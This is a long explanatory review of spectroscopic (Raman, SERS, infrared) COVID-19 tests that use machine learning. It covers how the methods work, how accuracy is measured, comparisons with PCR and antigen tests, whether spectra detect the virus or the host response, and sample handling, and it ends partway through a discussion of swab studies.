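# Diagnosing COVID-19 with spectroscopy and machine learning: feasibility, validation and regulatory approval

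## How spectroscopic tests work and how COVID-19 is diagnosed now

Spectroscopy measures how matter absorbs, emits or scatters light of different wavelengths. Each kind of molecule alters light in its own way, so chemists use spectroscopy to identify substances. In a spectroscopic test for COVID-19, an instrument shines light on saliva, a nasal swab or blood serum (the clear fluid that remains after blood clots) and records a spectrum. A machine-learning model then uses the spectrum to classify the sample as infected or uninfected. The model is trained on spectra from people whose infection status was already established by another test.

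Research groups published many such tests from 2020 onwards. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, still circulates. Scribner (2026) reported in *This new COVID variant is spreading fast. What to know about "Perijove"* that infections were growing or probably growing in 47 US states in late November 2026, although overall activity remained low. Doctors diagnose COVID-19 by detecting the virus's genetic material or proteins, and a spectroscopic test has to compete with the products that already do this.

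### From molecular vibrations to a spectrum

The bonds in a molecule constantly stretch and bend, rather like springs. In the simplest model, two atoms joined by one spring, the frequency of vibration is proportional to √(k/μ), where k is the stiffness of the bond and μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) combines the two masses. Bonds to hydrogen, the lightest atom, therefore vibrate fast, and a double bond vibrates faster than a single bond between the same atoms. Spectroscopists express these frequencies as wavenumbers, the number of waves that fit into one centimetre (cm⁻¹). Wavenumber is the horizontal axis of the spectrum, so the position of a peak, or band, indicates a type of bond.

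Raman spectroscopy measures molecular vibrations using scattered laser light. Most of the light leaves the sample at its original wavelength, but a small fraction loses some energy to a vibrating molecule and leaves at a longer wavelength. The energy lost, expressed in wavenumbers, equals the wavenumber of the vibration. With a 785-nanometre laser, for example, a vibration at 1003 cm⁻¹ returns light at about 852 nanometres. Oancea, Seciu-Grama and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy* that this signal is often several orders of magnitude weaker than the laser, and that biological samples also fluoresce, producing a broad glow that can hide the Raman bands. However, water scatters little Raman light, so the method works on wet samples.

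In infrared spectroscopy, a molecule can absorb light that oscillates at the same frequency as one of its bond vibrations, provided the vibration shifts electric charge back and forth. Raman scattering depends instead on how far the vibration deforms the molecule's electron cloud, so some bands are strong by one method and nearly absent by the other. In attenuated total reflection Fourier-transform infrared (ATR-FTIR) spectroscopy, the sample rests on a crystal. An infrared beam inside the crystal reflects off the surface under the sample, and its field reaches roughly a micrometre into the sample, which absorbs some wavelengths. The instrument records all the wavelengths together and separates them with a Fourier transform.

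Infrared absorption is far stronger than Raman scattering, so a few microlitres of serum can give a clear spectrum. But water interferes seriously with the measurement because it absorbs infrared light strongly, with a band near 1640 cm⁻¹ that overlaps the main protein band. Laboratories commonly either dry the drop on the crystal first, which takes time and can leave an uneven film, or subtract the water spectrum mathematically.

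Surface-enhanced Raman spectroscopy (SERS) strengthens the weak Raman signal by placing molecules against a finely structured metal surface, usually gold or silver. The laser makes the metal's electrons oscillate together, which concentrates the light at the surface. Khristoforova, Bratchenko and Bratchenko (2023), in *Raman-Based Techniques in Medical Applications for Diagnostic Tasks*, put the gain at a thousandfold, and Oancea and colleagues note that SERS can detect single molecules. Because the gain fades within a few nanometres of the metal, the molecules that stick to the surface dominate the spectrum. A scarce molecule that binds readily to silver can therefore give a stronger signal than an abundant one that doesn't. Water interferes little directly, but the salts and proteins dissolved in it can compete for space on the metal or make metal particles clump.

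### Reading a spectrum

Most of the useful bands in a Raman spectrum of serum lie between 500 and 1800 cm⁻¹, the "fingerprint" region. Carbon–hydrogen bonds produce another group between 2700 and 3500 cm⁻¹. One of the easiest bands to find is a sharp peak near 1003 cm⁻¹, produced as the six-carbon ring in the amino acid phenylalanine expands and contracts. A broader band near 1655 cm⁻¹, called amide I, comes mainly from carbon–oxygen double bonds along the backbone of proteins. The amide III band, at roughly 1230 to 1300 cm⁻¹, varies with how a protein folds. Khristoforova and colleagues describe a study of an Alzheimer's-related protein in which a band at 1245 cm⁻¹ marked sheet-like folding and one at 1266 cm⁻¹ marked helices.

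An infrared spectrum of the same serum also has a strong amide I band, with amide II next to it near 1550 cm⁻¹, but its phenylalanine peak is faint. *Novel photonic methods for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Joshi, Shukla and Narayan, 2022) reviews an infrared study of pregnant women in which models separated the groups using amide I, amide II and CH₂ bending.

None of these bands is specific to COVID-19. Nearly every protein contains phenylalanine, so a taller peak at 1003 cm⁻¹ may only reflect more protein in the sample or a stronger laser. According to Khristoforova and colleagues, disease changes the height, width and position of existing Raman peaks rather than adding new ones, and these peaks already vary widely among healthy people. Researchers therefore use machine learning, which can weigh small changes at hundreds of wavenumbers together. This does not establish whether the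 changes come from the virus or from the body's response to it.

### Scores, thresholds and accuracy

A typical model reduces each spectrum to one score, say between 0 and 1, and the test is positive if the score reaches a decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. The invented counts below show how one model would classify the same 100 infected and 200 uninfected people at different thresholds.

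| Threshold | Infected: positive | Infected: negative | Uninfected: positive | Uninfected: negative | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 60 | 140 | 97% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 4 | 196 | 75% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold catches more infections but also causes more false positives. Scholtz, Ramoji and colleagues (2021) argue in *COVID-19 Diagnostics* that screening for a highly infectious disease may justify a low threshold, since it isolates more infected people even though some healthy people quarantine unnecessarily.

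The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Joining the three points above to each other and to the graph's bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.95. The 300 people form 100 × 200 = 20,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected person, and an AUC of 0.95 means that the infected person has the higher score in about 19,000 of them (ties count as half). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Joshi and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.956 for an infrared study that used about 3 microlitres of serum per person. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a clinic must choose one threshold, and two models with equal AUCs can perform quite differently there. The AUC also doesn't give the probability that a positive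 result is right, which depends on how common the infection is as well as on the test.

All these measures need a reference standard, the procedure whose answer counts as the truth. For COVID-19 it is usually RT-PCR.

### COVID-19 tests at the end of 2026

In RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), a laboratory usually extracts the virus's genetic material, RNA, from a swab or saliva, converts it into DNA, and copies chosen stretches repeatedly. Each cycle can roughly double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can multiply the target up to a billionfold. A fluorescent signal appears once there is enough DNA. The number of cycles this takes, called the Ct value, is a rough measure of viral load, with lower values indicating more virus in the sample.

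According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Overview of Testing for SARS-CoV-2*, most molecular tests return results in one to three days and cost about $75 to $100. They are the most sensitive tests available, but because of this sensitivity, people can keep testing positive for up to 90 days, long after they have stopped being infectious.

Rapid molecular tests use the same chemistry, or a related method that needs no heating cycles, in a cartridge that staff can run near the patient. The Cobas Liat, a PCR device made by Roche, takes less than 30 minutes, according to *Analytical performance evaluation of a multiplex real-time RT-PCR kit for simultaneous detection* (2025). *SARS-CoV-2 Point-of-Care Testing Modalities* (Hetta, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists 5 to 13 minutes for another device, ID NOW. Waiting and sampling add to these times. In an emergency department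 described in *Molecular Point-of-Care Testing for Respiratory Infections*, a 2026 review, the median time from a patient's arrival to the result was 46 minutes, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

The newest accuracy figures are just as good. In *From triplex to tetraplex*, Luukinen, Lång and colleagues (2026) ran a new Liat assay on 315 stored Finnish samples from 2025. It detected all 37 SARS-CoV-2 infections and gave 5 false positives among 278 uninfected samples, a specificity of 98.2%. The laboratory PCR detected 35 of the 37, with a specificity of 99.3%. This doesn't show that the Liat is more accurate than the laboratory PCR, because when the two disagreed, the researchers ran a third test and took the majority result. The Liat's own result therefore helped determine which samples counted as infected. Hetta and colleagues cite a much larger review of 123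 studies, which found a pooled sensitivity of about 92.8% for molecular tests at the point of care.

Antigen tests, the strips used at home and in clinics, detect a viral protein. One antibody carries a coloured or fluorescent label, and another is fixed in a line on the strip. Viral protein binds to both, which holds the label at the line and makes it visible. The tests take 15 to 30 minutes and cost about $5 to $50, according to the CDC. They rarely give false positives but miss more infections than PCR tests. *Performance of self-performed SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen test* (2024) pooled 45 studies of 50,897 people and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity that rounds to 100%.

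Antigen tests can perform worse in routine practice. Fanshawe, Tonner and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy evaluation of a point-of-care antigen test*, tested 481 people with symptoms at English general practices in 2023 and 2024. The test found 19 of 27 infections, a sensitivity of 70.4%, and correctly gave a negative result for 451 of 454 uninfected people, a specificity of 99.3%. The team had hoped for 150 infections, and with only 27 the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 50% and 86%. Even so, most of the missed infections had higher Ct values. Based on one of the two viral genes that the laboratory measured, the test found 17 of 18 infections with a Ct value below 25 and 2 of 9 above it.

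The timing of an antigen test matters for the same reason. *Management of SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, the Polish clinical guidelines for 2025, reports that antigen test sensitivity is 30% to 60% on the first day of symptoms and 80% to 93% on the fourth, then falls sharply after the fifth. CDC therefore relays advice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, to repeat a negative antigen test after 48 hours, for a total of two tests in people with symptoms and three in people without.

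New variants have had only a limited effect on these tests. A deletion in the gene for the virus's spike protein made one target of a widely used PCR test fail, but the test's other targets still worked, and manufacturers have since moved towards targeting genes that mutate less. For antigen tests, Hetta and colleagues cite a Singapore study of 8,620 clinical encounters in which sensitivity held at 84.6% across three successive Omicron lineages. In December 2025 the World Health Organization prequalified its first two COVID-19 antigen tests, which allows United Nations agencies to buy them (WHO, 2025).

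### Why researchers turned to spectroscopy in 2020

PCR tests arrived quickly after China released the viral genome in January 2020, but demand often exceeded supply. Laboratories ran short of reagents (the enzymes and other chemicals that each test uses), and some pooled samples from several people to stretch their supplies. Antigen tests took longer to develop because they need a matched pair of antibodies. Joshi and colleagues add that samples had to be transported where testing facilities were scarce, which added expense and delay.

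Scholtz and colleagues argued for Raman spectroscopy because new sensors that still detected RNA, antigens or antibodies would face the same reagent shortages. A Raman test needs no primers or antibodies, so in principle it could work without those reagents or advance knowledge of the viral genome. It also leaves the sample intact for a confirmatory PCR. They expected identification to take under 10 minutes once sample preparation and a reference database were in place. They also said researchers could easily adapt an existing automated analysis program to later epidemics. In an early study of healthy and artificially spiked samples, the program was 91.6% accurate.

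Spectroscopic tests often need reagents even when the measurement itself does not. In an infrared study reviewed by Joshi and colleagues, Kitane and colleagues reached 97% sensitivity and 98.3% specificity on samples from 280 patients within minutes, but only after extracting the RNA, which takes reagents. Scholtz and colleagues hoped to avoid the supply problem, but the method they considered most promising for isolating virus for a Raman instrument, capture by antibodies or similar probes, would bring it back. SERS also uses up metal surfaces. Updating the software for a new disease requires spectra from patients who have it, and those patients must first be diagnosed by other means.

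Spectroscopy has also lost most of its speed advantage, now that an antigen strip costing a few dollars gives a result in 15 minutes without an instrument. A spectroscopic test could still improve on the strips by missing fewer infections at about the same speed, or by sparing people the swab.

To get there, a maker first has to define the test's intended use: who takes it, where, who runs it and what decision follows. The next steps are roughly as follows.

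1. Staff collect a sample, store it and prepare it for the instrument.
2. The instrument records a spectrum, and software reduces noise and background.
3. Developers train a model on infected and uninfected people, and estimate its accuracy on people whose data they kept out of the training.
4. They lock the model, which means fixing every processing step, parameter and threshold.
5. They show that other instruments of the same design give the same answers.
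6. Independent sites try the locked model on new patients, against RT-PCR.
7. The maker compares the resulting accuracy with what the intended use demands.
8. A regulator examines the evidence and authorises the product or turns it down.

In a 2026 survey of medical Raman spectroscopy, Oancea and colleagues still list small datasets, differences between instruments and inadequate external validation among the main obstacles to clinical use.

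## What a spectrum detects: the virus or the body's response

A model that separates infected from uninfected people may use either of two signals, or both. In direct detection, the model uses spectral bands from the virus itself, which consists of RNA, proteins and a fatty membrane. In host-response detection, it uses changes that the infection causes in the chemistry of saliva or blood, such as added antibodies and inflammatory proteins. Accuracy figures alone don't show which signal a model uses, but the signal affects which people the test will misclassify.

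### How much virus a sample contains

A rough estimate of mass shows how hard direct detection is. Wood, Kochan and colleagues (2021), in *Infrared based saliva screening test for COVID-19*, cite an average of about 380,000 copies of viral RNA per millilitre in the saliva of COVID-19 patients. Their electron microscope images show virus particles about 120 nanometres across. A sphere of diameter d has a volume of πd³/6, here about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm³. At a density of roughly 1.2 g/cm³ it weighs 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ g, or about one femtogram. Suppose each RNA copy comes from one complete particle, which is an overestimate because some of the RNA is loose or inside shed cells. The virus in a millilitre of saliva then weighs

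380,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ g ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ g, or 0.4 nanograms.

The same millilitre contains very roughly 1 milligram of protein, over two million times as much. Viral RNA is scarcer still. The genome has just under 30,000 nucleotides at about 330 g/mol each, so one copy weighs about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ g and the 380,000 copies together weigh about 6 picograms.

The table repeats the calculation for other viral loads. The viral load in the first row is close to the lowest concentration at which Barauna and colleagues (2021) reported detecting virus they added to saliva.

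| RNA copies per mL | Mass of virus per mL | Mass of protein ÷ mass of virus | Virus particles in a 2-microlitre drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1.8 picograms | about 600 million | 3 |
| 380,000 | 0.4 nanograms | about 2.4 million | 760 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 micrograms | about 900 | 2 million |

Infrared absorption and ordinary Raman scattering grow roughly in proportion to the amount of material, so at the average load the virus adds less than a millionth to the signal from salivary protein. Repeat measurements of the same saliva might differ by 1%, which would be good for a dried drop. Even if combining many wavenumbers gave a thousand independent readings, averaging them would reduce this random noise only about 32-fold, leaving it hundreds of times larger than the viral signal. Protein levels also differ between people by far more than 1%.

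Wood and colleagues point out that Raman microscopes have a further difficulty because their laser spot is only about 1 micrometre wide. If a 5-microlitre drop with the average viral load dried evenly over a circle 8 millimetres wide, only about one spot in 30,000 would contain a virus particle.

Direct detection may still be possible in some designs. Some patients have thousands of times more virus than average. A laboratory can also purify the virus, trap it on a surface or extract its RNA before the measurement, and SERS amplifies the signal from molecules that reach the metal surface. But a claim to detect the virus in untreated saliva at ordinary viral loads needs very strong evidence.

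### Evidence for a viral signal

Barauna and colleagues added inactivated virus to saliva in a series of dilutions and recorded ATR-FTIR spectra. They reported that even the weakest dilution changed the spectrum, mainly at wavenumbers they associated with RNA. They then measured throat swabs from patients directly on the instrument. In a blind test, their model reached a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%.

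The dilution experiment is hard to reconcile with the estimate above. A drop of the weakest dilution would contain a handful of particles, far too few to absorb a measurable amount of infrared light. More likely, something else varied between the samples, such as salts, proteins or cell debris from the virus stock. Diluting the same fluid without virus would test this. The swab result suggests that infected and uninfected patients' swabs differed, but host chemistry could also explain that. Wood and colleagues also noticed that Barauna's spectra of purified virus lacked the amide bands expected from viral proteins and the characteristic bands of RNA.

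Wood's team obtained a more convincing spectrum of the virus, which shows that the virus is recognisable when concentrated. They grew it in cells, fixed it with formalin, purified it and dried it on an infrared window. Microscopy confirmed that the deposit contained virus particles. The infrared spectrum had protein bands at 1657 and 1547 cm⁻¹, a lipid band at 1740 cm⁻¹ and several bands that the team assigned to RNA. In the Raman spectrum, many bands matched those of purified RNA, including one at 813 cm⁻¹ that is specific to RNA.

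The team then tested saliva, dried on reflective slides, from 57 people who came to the Royal Melbourne Hospital with COVID-like symptoms. Their model correctly classified 27 of 29 infected people and 23 of 28 uninfected people, with an AUC of 0.90. Wood and colleagues attributed the separation mainly to viral RNA, because the bands that differed between the groups (1237, 1121, 1078 and 940 cm⁻¹) resembled those of the purified virus.

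That argument is weak, partly for reasons given in the paper. Formalin residue contributes a band at 1235 cm⁻¹ to the spectrum of the purified virus, and the fluid used to transport the saliva has one at 1078 cm⁻¹. RNA from human cells and mouth bacteria absorbs in the same region, as do sugar-bearing proteins. Some of the infected samples also contained so little virus that they were at the detection limit of PCR. The protein bands were stronger on average in infected saliva, and Wood and colleagues thought viral proteins or the patients' antibodies were the likely cause. Given the masses involved, only the antibodies or other human proteins could plausibly make a visible difference.

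In the highly accurate infrared study of 280 patients, Kitane and colleagues (2021) removed most of the competing protein by extracting the RNA first. According to Joshi and colleagues, Kitane's team attributed three broad regions of the spectrum to RNA: 600–1350, 1500–1700 and 2300–3900 cm⁻¹. Measuring extracted RNA is a much better way to detect the virus directly, but extraction also collects human and bacterial RNA, and many commercial kits add "carrier" RNA to reduce losses. A millilitre of fluid with the average salivary load would yield only about 6 picograms of viral RNA, too little for an ordinary infrared instrument to detect. Unless most of the infected patients had very high viral loads, the model was probably using some other difference between the extracts.

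The most detailed measurements of viral RNA come from Pezzotti, Yasukochi and colleagues (2026), in *Raman Analysis of RNA Nucleotide Strands From SARS‐CoV‐2 Variants and Subvariants*. They studied 20 strains: the original Japanese isolate, seven variants from Alpha to Mu, and 12 Omicron subvariants. The team grew each strain in a laboratory cell line, so none of the samples came directly from patients. They extracted RNA from the culture fluid with a commercial kit and averaged ten Raman spectra from different points on the same RNA sample.

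Principal component analysis, which summarises a set of spectra by the few patterns that vary most, failed to separate most of the strains. Pezzotti and colleagues therefore converted each spectrum into a "Raman barcode", a concept from their earlier work on the Alpha variant, *Raman Molecular Fingerprints of SARS‐CoV‐2 British Variant* (2021). Software first splits the spectrum into overlapping bands. Each band becomes a line whose thickness is proportional to the band's width, and the gap before the next line is proportional to the band's area. All 20 barcodes differed, so they concluded that the method can distinguish the strains.

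But two samples of the same strain would also give slightly different barcodes, because noise, impurities and drying affect the widths and areas of bands. To identify a strain, the method has to give nearly the same barcode whenever someone grows and extracts that strain afresh. The study reports only one averaged spectrum per strain, so it can't show whether the method does this.

Two of the Omicron samples have genomes of the same length, with the same proportions of the four RNA bases, but estimates from the Raman bands put uracil at 41.0% of the bases in one and 29.5% in the other. Pezzotti and colleagues attribute such discrepancies partly to RNA folding, which does affect Raman intensities, but their computer predictions give these two genomes almost identical folding, with 574 and 576 hairpin loops. Ordinary variation between samples might explain the gap just as well. They acknowledge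 that they still have to establish how much RNA a clinical sample would need and how pure it would have to be. They describe the method as a complement to sequencing.

### Evidence for a host signal

An Australian team used infrared spectroscopy to study the host response in infected cells, infected mice and human saliva. In the cell experiment, viral RNA in the culture fluid increased about a billionfold within 24 hours, but the fluid's spectrum barely changed apart from a rise in the amide I band. Clearer differences appeared only at 48 hours. By then, virus that the team had treated with ultraviolet light so that it couldn't multiply had also altered the spectrum. So the spectrum didn't simply follow the amount of viral RNA.

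The mouse experiment pointed to specific host proteins. Four days after infection, fluid rinsed from the animals' mouths had a stronger amide II band and contained more protein than fluid from mice given disabled virus. A separate protein analysis found higher levels of several mouse kallikreins, a family of protein-cutting enzymes, and of mouse proteins that regulate immunity.

In human saliva, the team's model correctly classified 43 of 46 people who were PCR-positive on the day of sampling and 33 of 44 uninfected controls. Another 14 people had recently had COVID-19 but were PCR-negative when sampled, and the model classed 10 of them as uninfected. The signal therefore seems to have faded at about the same time as the virus, which is consistent with detecting either the virus itself or a short-lived immune response.

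In other studies, the signal outlasted the infection. *COVID-19 salivary Raman fingerprint* (2021) reports that saliva from recovered people who tested negative still partly resembled saliva from current patients. According to the review *Raman spectroscopy for viral diagnostics*, peaks at 1048 and 1126 cm⁻¹ were higher in both groups than in healthy people. In *Combining label-free Raman spectroscopy with machine learning to monitor COVID-19 disease* (2026), patients' spectra became more like those of controls after discharge but had not fully returned to normal months after symptoms began.

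Blood cells also change. *Raman Spectroscopy Can Identify Acute and Persistent Biochemical Changes in Leukocytes* (2025) compared white blood cells from patients who had sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) after COVID-19 with cells from patients whose sepsis had other causes. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for telling the two groups apart ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 and was highest six months after the acute illness, when few patients would still have had detectable virus. Viral material is a poor explanation for a difference that peaks so late, though the two groups may also have differed in treatment or earlier health.

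Some changes fade sooner. In *SARS-CoV-2 Infects Red Blood Cell Progenitors and Dysregulates Hemoglobin and Iron Metabolism*, the Raman bands of haemoglobin in red blood cells distinguished current patients from both healthy and convalescent people. How long a host signal lasts may therefore depend on which cells or fluid the test uses.

Some of the host differences may be unrelated to infection. Khristoforova and colleagues describe a SERS study of saliva from 14 infected and 14 healthy people in which two of the peaks that differed between the groups came from thiocyanate. Wood's team also saw a thiocyanate band, which was slightly weaker on average in infected people. Thiocyanate levels depend on diet and smoking, so if one group contained more smokers, a model could separate the groups by smoking instead of infection. Banerjee and colleagues combined infrared spectra with clinical details,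 and diabetes was among the strongest predictors, according to a review by Joshi and colleagues.

### Why band assignments can mislead

Researchers usually assign bands to particular molecules to decide whether they have detected the virus or the host. But many molecules share the same types of bond, so their bands appear at similar positions. The review of viral diagnostics describes a serum study by Goulart and colleagues with 40 infected and 54 uninfected samples, in which bands attributed to antibodies, tryptophan and nucleic acids increased with infection. The antibody assignment is plausible because antibodies rise after infection. But tryptophan occurs in many human proteins, and blood contains human DNA and RNA, so the other two assignments don't show that the spectra detected the virus.

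The difficulty is worse in SERS because a molecule's spectrum changes when it sticks to metal. *Adsorption of serum components on Ag colloids* (Gobbato, Fornasaro and colleagues, 2025) examined how papers published from 2015 to 2023 interpreted SERS spectra of serum taken with the most common set-up, silver particles and a 785-nanometre laser. The spectra looked similar across laboratories, but the interpretations differed. Most papers assigned the band at 638 cm⁻¹, usually the strongest, to the amino acid tyrosine, while others assigned it to lactose, uric acid or methionine.

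The group, based at the University of Trieste, traced these assignments back through the papers' citations. Many papers cited others that offered no experimental evidence, only citations to earlier work. Several chains ended at an ordinary Raman spectrum of tyrosine, which has a band at 641 cm⁻¹ and another, five times as strong, at 828 cm⁻¹. If tyrosine produced the first band in the serum spectra in the way these papers assumed, the second should have appeared as well, but the serum spectra have no band there.

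Gobbato and colleagues then tested the assignments in several ways:

- They measured 53 biomolecules separately on silver. At the concentrations normally found in blood, tyrosine and lactose gave no signal. Uric acid, a waste product that the kidneys remove, gave a strong spectrum that matched most of the serum bands, and the related molecule hypoxanthine gave a weak band at 725 cm⁻¹.
- They added molecules to serum, in case other substances in serum helped them reach the metal. Extra uric acid roughly doubled the 638 cm⁻¹ band and extra hypoxanthine roughly doubled the 725 cm⁻¹ band, in line with the increase in concentration. Extra tyrosine, lactose and most of the other candidates had no significant effect.
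- They destroyed the uric acid with an enzyme, uricase, and most of the bands disappeared. Serum with added hypoxanthine kept its hypoxanthine signal, so the enzyme had not simply blocked SERS altogether.
- They measured serum from 81 donors. The spectra of uric acid and hypoxanthine together reproduced the donors' spectra well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and about 90% of the variation between donors was linked mostly to these two molecules.

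One remaining band, between 1650 and 1660 cm⁻¹, is close to where the protein band amide I usually appears. The group bound uric acid to albumin, the main protein in serum, and found a strong band at 1659 cm⁻¹. When they used uric acid containing heavier carbon and nitrogen atoms, the band moved to 1653 cm⁻¹. The albumin was unchanged, so the band had to come from the uric acid. A researcher relying on position alone could easily have mistaken it for a protein band.

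Separate tests in *Label-Free Surface Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy for Cancer Detection* (2022) support part of this result. Adding amino acids, urea or mannose to serum, usually at concentrations far above those in the body, did not change the shape of its SERS spectrum.

The Trieste researchers first proposed the uric acid explanation in 2014. They told Strachan that they had contacted researchers who had published conflicting papers and tried to submit formal comments, with little effect (*How Methodological Flaws Distorted a Decade of Serum SERS Studies*, 2026). Strachan interviewed only the Trieste group, and the article includes no response from the researchers the group criticises.

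The finding is limited to serum and plasma measured on silver with near-infrared light at normal blood acidity. Other metals, lasers or acidity levels could produce signals from different molecules, and Gobbato and colleagues can't rule out contributions from other molecules in patients with particular diseases. The finding also doesn't apply to infrared or ordinary Raman spectra, because their signals don't depend on molecules sticking to silver.

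Assigning a band to the wrong molecule doesn't make a model inaccurate, because the model uses the height of the band at 638 cm⁻¹, however researchers label it. But the assignment does affect how confident we can be that the model will work elsewhere. If a COVID-19 test based on serum SERS mostly measures uric acid and hypoxanthine, then kidney disease, gout and some medicines could all affect its results. The Trieste group recommends concentrating on conditions in which the two molecules are already known to be informative. Its examples include kidney disease, liver disease, cardiovascular disease and malaria, but not COVID-19.

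### Influenza, early infection and new variants

Detecting the virus directly would not necessarily distinguish COVID-19 from influenza. Both viruses consist of RNA, proteins and a fatty membrane, so their strongest bands overlap, and a model would have to rely on small differences in an already tiny signal. Influenza also causes inflammation and antibody production, so a test based on the body's response could confuse the two diseases as well. However, Joshi and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues reported separating COVID-19 from other respiratory infections using infrared spectra of serum. The body's response to the two diseases may well differ enough for a useful test, but developers can only find out by including influenza patients in their studies.

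The two hypotheses predict different errors. A direct test should work best at high viral loads and miss people with little virus, much as antigen tests do. A host-response test might miss people early in infection, before their bodies have reacted, and could give false positives in people who have recovered. Antibodies usually take a week or more to appear after symptoms begin, although other immune responses start within days. Researchers can test the hypotheses by comparing the model's scores with Ct values and by sampling the same people repeatedly from exposure to recovery. A score that rises and falls with viral load would favour direct detection, especially if it did so before symptoms began. A score that stays high for weeks after PCR turns negative would indicate a host response.

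New variants should have little effect on a direct test that only has to detect the virus. Across the 20 strains that Pezzotti and colleagues studied, genome length differs by only about half a per cent, and the proportions of the bases hardly differ. This similarity would also make variants difficult to tell apart in a patient's sample. A host-response test doesn't depend on the viral sequence either, but it depends on how people react to infection. Most of the patients in the 2020 studies were encountering the virus for the first time. By 2026 most adults had been vaccinated, infected or both, so a model trained on the earlier patients may have learned a response that is now much less common.

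## Collecting, storing and preparing the sample

Infection changes the spectrum of saliva or blood only slightly, and factors such as food, storage and drying also change it. When these effects are random, they add noise and the test misses more infections. But if they differ between the infected and uninfected groups, a model can learn to recognise those differences instead of the disease.

Ember, Daoust and colleagues (2022), a group in Montreal, collected saliva from 550 people at a walk-in testing clinic for *Saliva-based detection of COVID-19 infection in a real-world setting*. They used a Raman microscope to analyse samples from 33 infected and 38 uninfected people, and their best models reached an AUC of 0.80.

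### From the mouth to the tube

Volunteers at the Montreal clinic gave saliva between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They wiped off any lipstick or lip balm, rinsed their mouths three times with bottled water, and waited 5 to 10 minutes for saliva to build up. Each then spat at least 1.5 millilitres into a plastic tube, which staff put straight into a refrigerator at 4 °C.

The rinse removes food, and the wait lets fresh saliva replace the water left in the mouth. The group added the step of wiping off lipstick after finding pigment signals in spectra from volunteers who had worn it. Wiping didn't always remove all of it. Before training their models, Ember and colleagues discarded very noisy or oddly shaped spectra from a few people, citing leftover lipstick as one cause.

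Saliva also changes over the day and with meals. *Salivary biomarkers in oral cancer diagnosis* (2026) advises collecting it between 9 and 11 a.m., at least 90 minutes after eating, drinking, smoking or brushing teeth. A testing clinic can't easily impose these rules on people who arrive with symptoms at lunchtime. The Montreal group wanted a test that works at any hour, but it collected samples only during a four-hour period in the middle of the day, so its evidence for this is limited.

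Saliva collected by chewing differs from saliva collected by spitting, because chewing makes the salivary glands release more saliva with a different mix of proteins. *Salivary-based protein and RNA biomarkers as early diagnostic Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease* (2026) therefore warns against treating stimulated and unstimulated saliva as interchangeable. The collecting device can also remove molecules. Campanella, Legnaioli and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of the Preanalytical Step for Human Saliva Analysis*, pooled saliva from ten healthy volunteers and soaked half of it into a commercial polymer swab for five minutes before spinning it out. The infrared spectra of the two halves differed, mainly in bands from proteins that carry many sugar chains, probably because the swab had held back some of the mucins, the proteins that make saliva slippery. Differences between people can't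 explain the result, because both halves came from the same pool.

### Swabs in transport medium

Most COVID-19 testing in 2020 used nose or throat swabs, which staff dropped into viral transport medium, a salt solution that usually contains added protein and antibiotics. Leftover medium from PCR testing gave researchers a large and convenient supply of samples. But 3 millilitres of medium dilutes 0.1 millilitres of mucus about 30-fold, and the medium has its own spectrum.

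Nogueira, Leal and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid diagnosis of COVID-19 using FT-IR ATR spectroscopy and machine learning*, studied such samples from 243 patients in two Brazilian states. The states' central laboratories used different media, so the team built a separate model for each medium. They dried 5 microlitres of each sample on aluminium foil for two hours, pressed the foil onto the instrument's crystal, and subtracted the spectrum of the medium.

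| | First medium | Second medium |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 40 | 111 |
| Uninfected patients | 25 | 67 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 87% |
| Specificity | 66% | 64% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.82 |

These figures may be too high, since the team treated repeat spectra from the same patient as independent samples. The close agreement between the two columns is also weak evidence about whether the medium matters, because the two models relied on largely different wavenumbers and the team did not test either model on samples in the other medium. Hospitals, staff and patients differed between the states as well. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that routine use would need standard swabs, medium and handling.

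A much larger Finnish study had weaker results. Heino, Rieppo and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of attenuated total reflection Fourier-transform infrared spectroscopy for detecting COVID-19*, used leftovers from 1,116 routine swabs, half of them PCR-positive, which the laboratory had stored at −20 °C. The researchers thawed the samples, added a lysis buffer (a mixture that breaks the virus open) and placed 1 microlitre on the crystal. They took ten spectra in a row as each drop dried, kept the last one, and averaged the results from three drops per sample. The AUC was only 0.67 to 0.68, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 64%.

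To check that this wasn't luck, the team ran a label permutation test. They randomly shuffled the "infected" and "uninfected" labels among the samples, repeated the whole analysis and recorded the AUC, and did this 1,000 times. Shuffling breaks any real link between spectrum and label, so the resulting AUCs show what chance alone can produce. The P value was below 0.001, so none of the 1,000 shuffled analyses matched the real one.

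The spectra therefore contain some information about who tested positive, but the permutation test can't identify its source. In this dataset, 52% of the infected patients were male, compared with 42% of the uninfected. A model that detected only sex would have an AUC of about 0.55 and, with so many samples, would very probably pass the same test. A model that detected only a difference in storage time between the groups could also pass.

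Heino and colleagues thought dilution in the medium and buffer was the main reason for the modest result. They pointed to Barauna's study, in which undiluted swabs touched the crystal and accuracy was 90%. They also suggested that drops dried unevenly, that RNA broke down in the freezer, and that some of the people tested had no symptoms and perhaps little virus.

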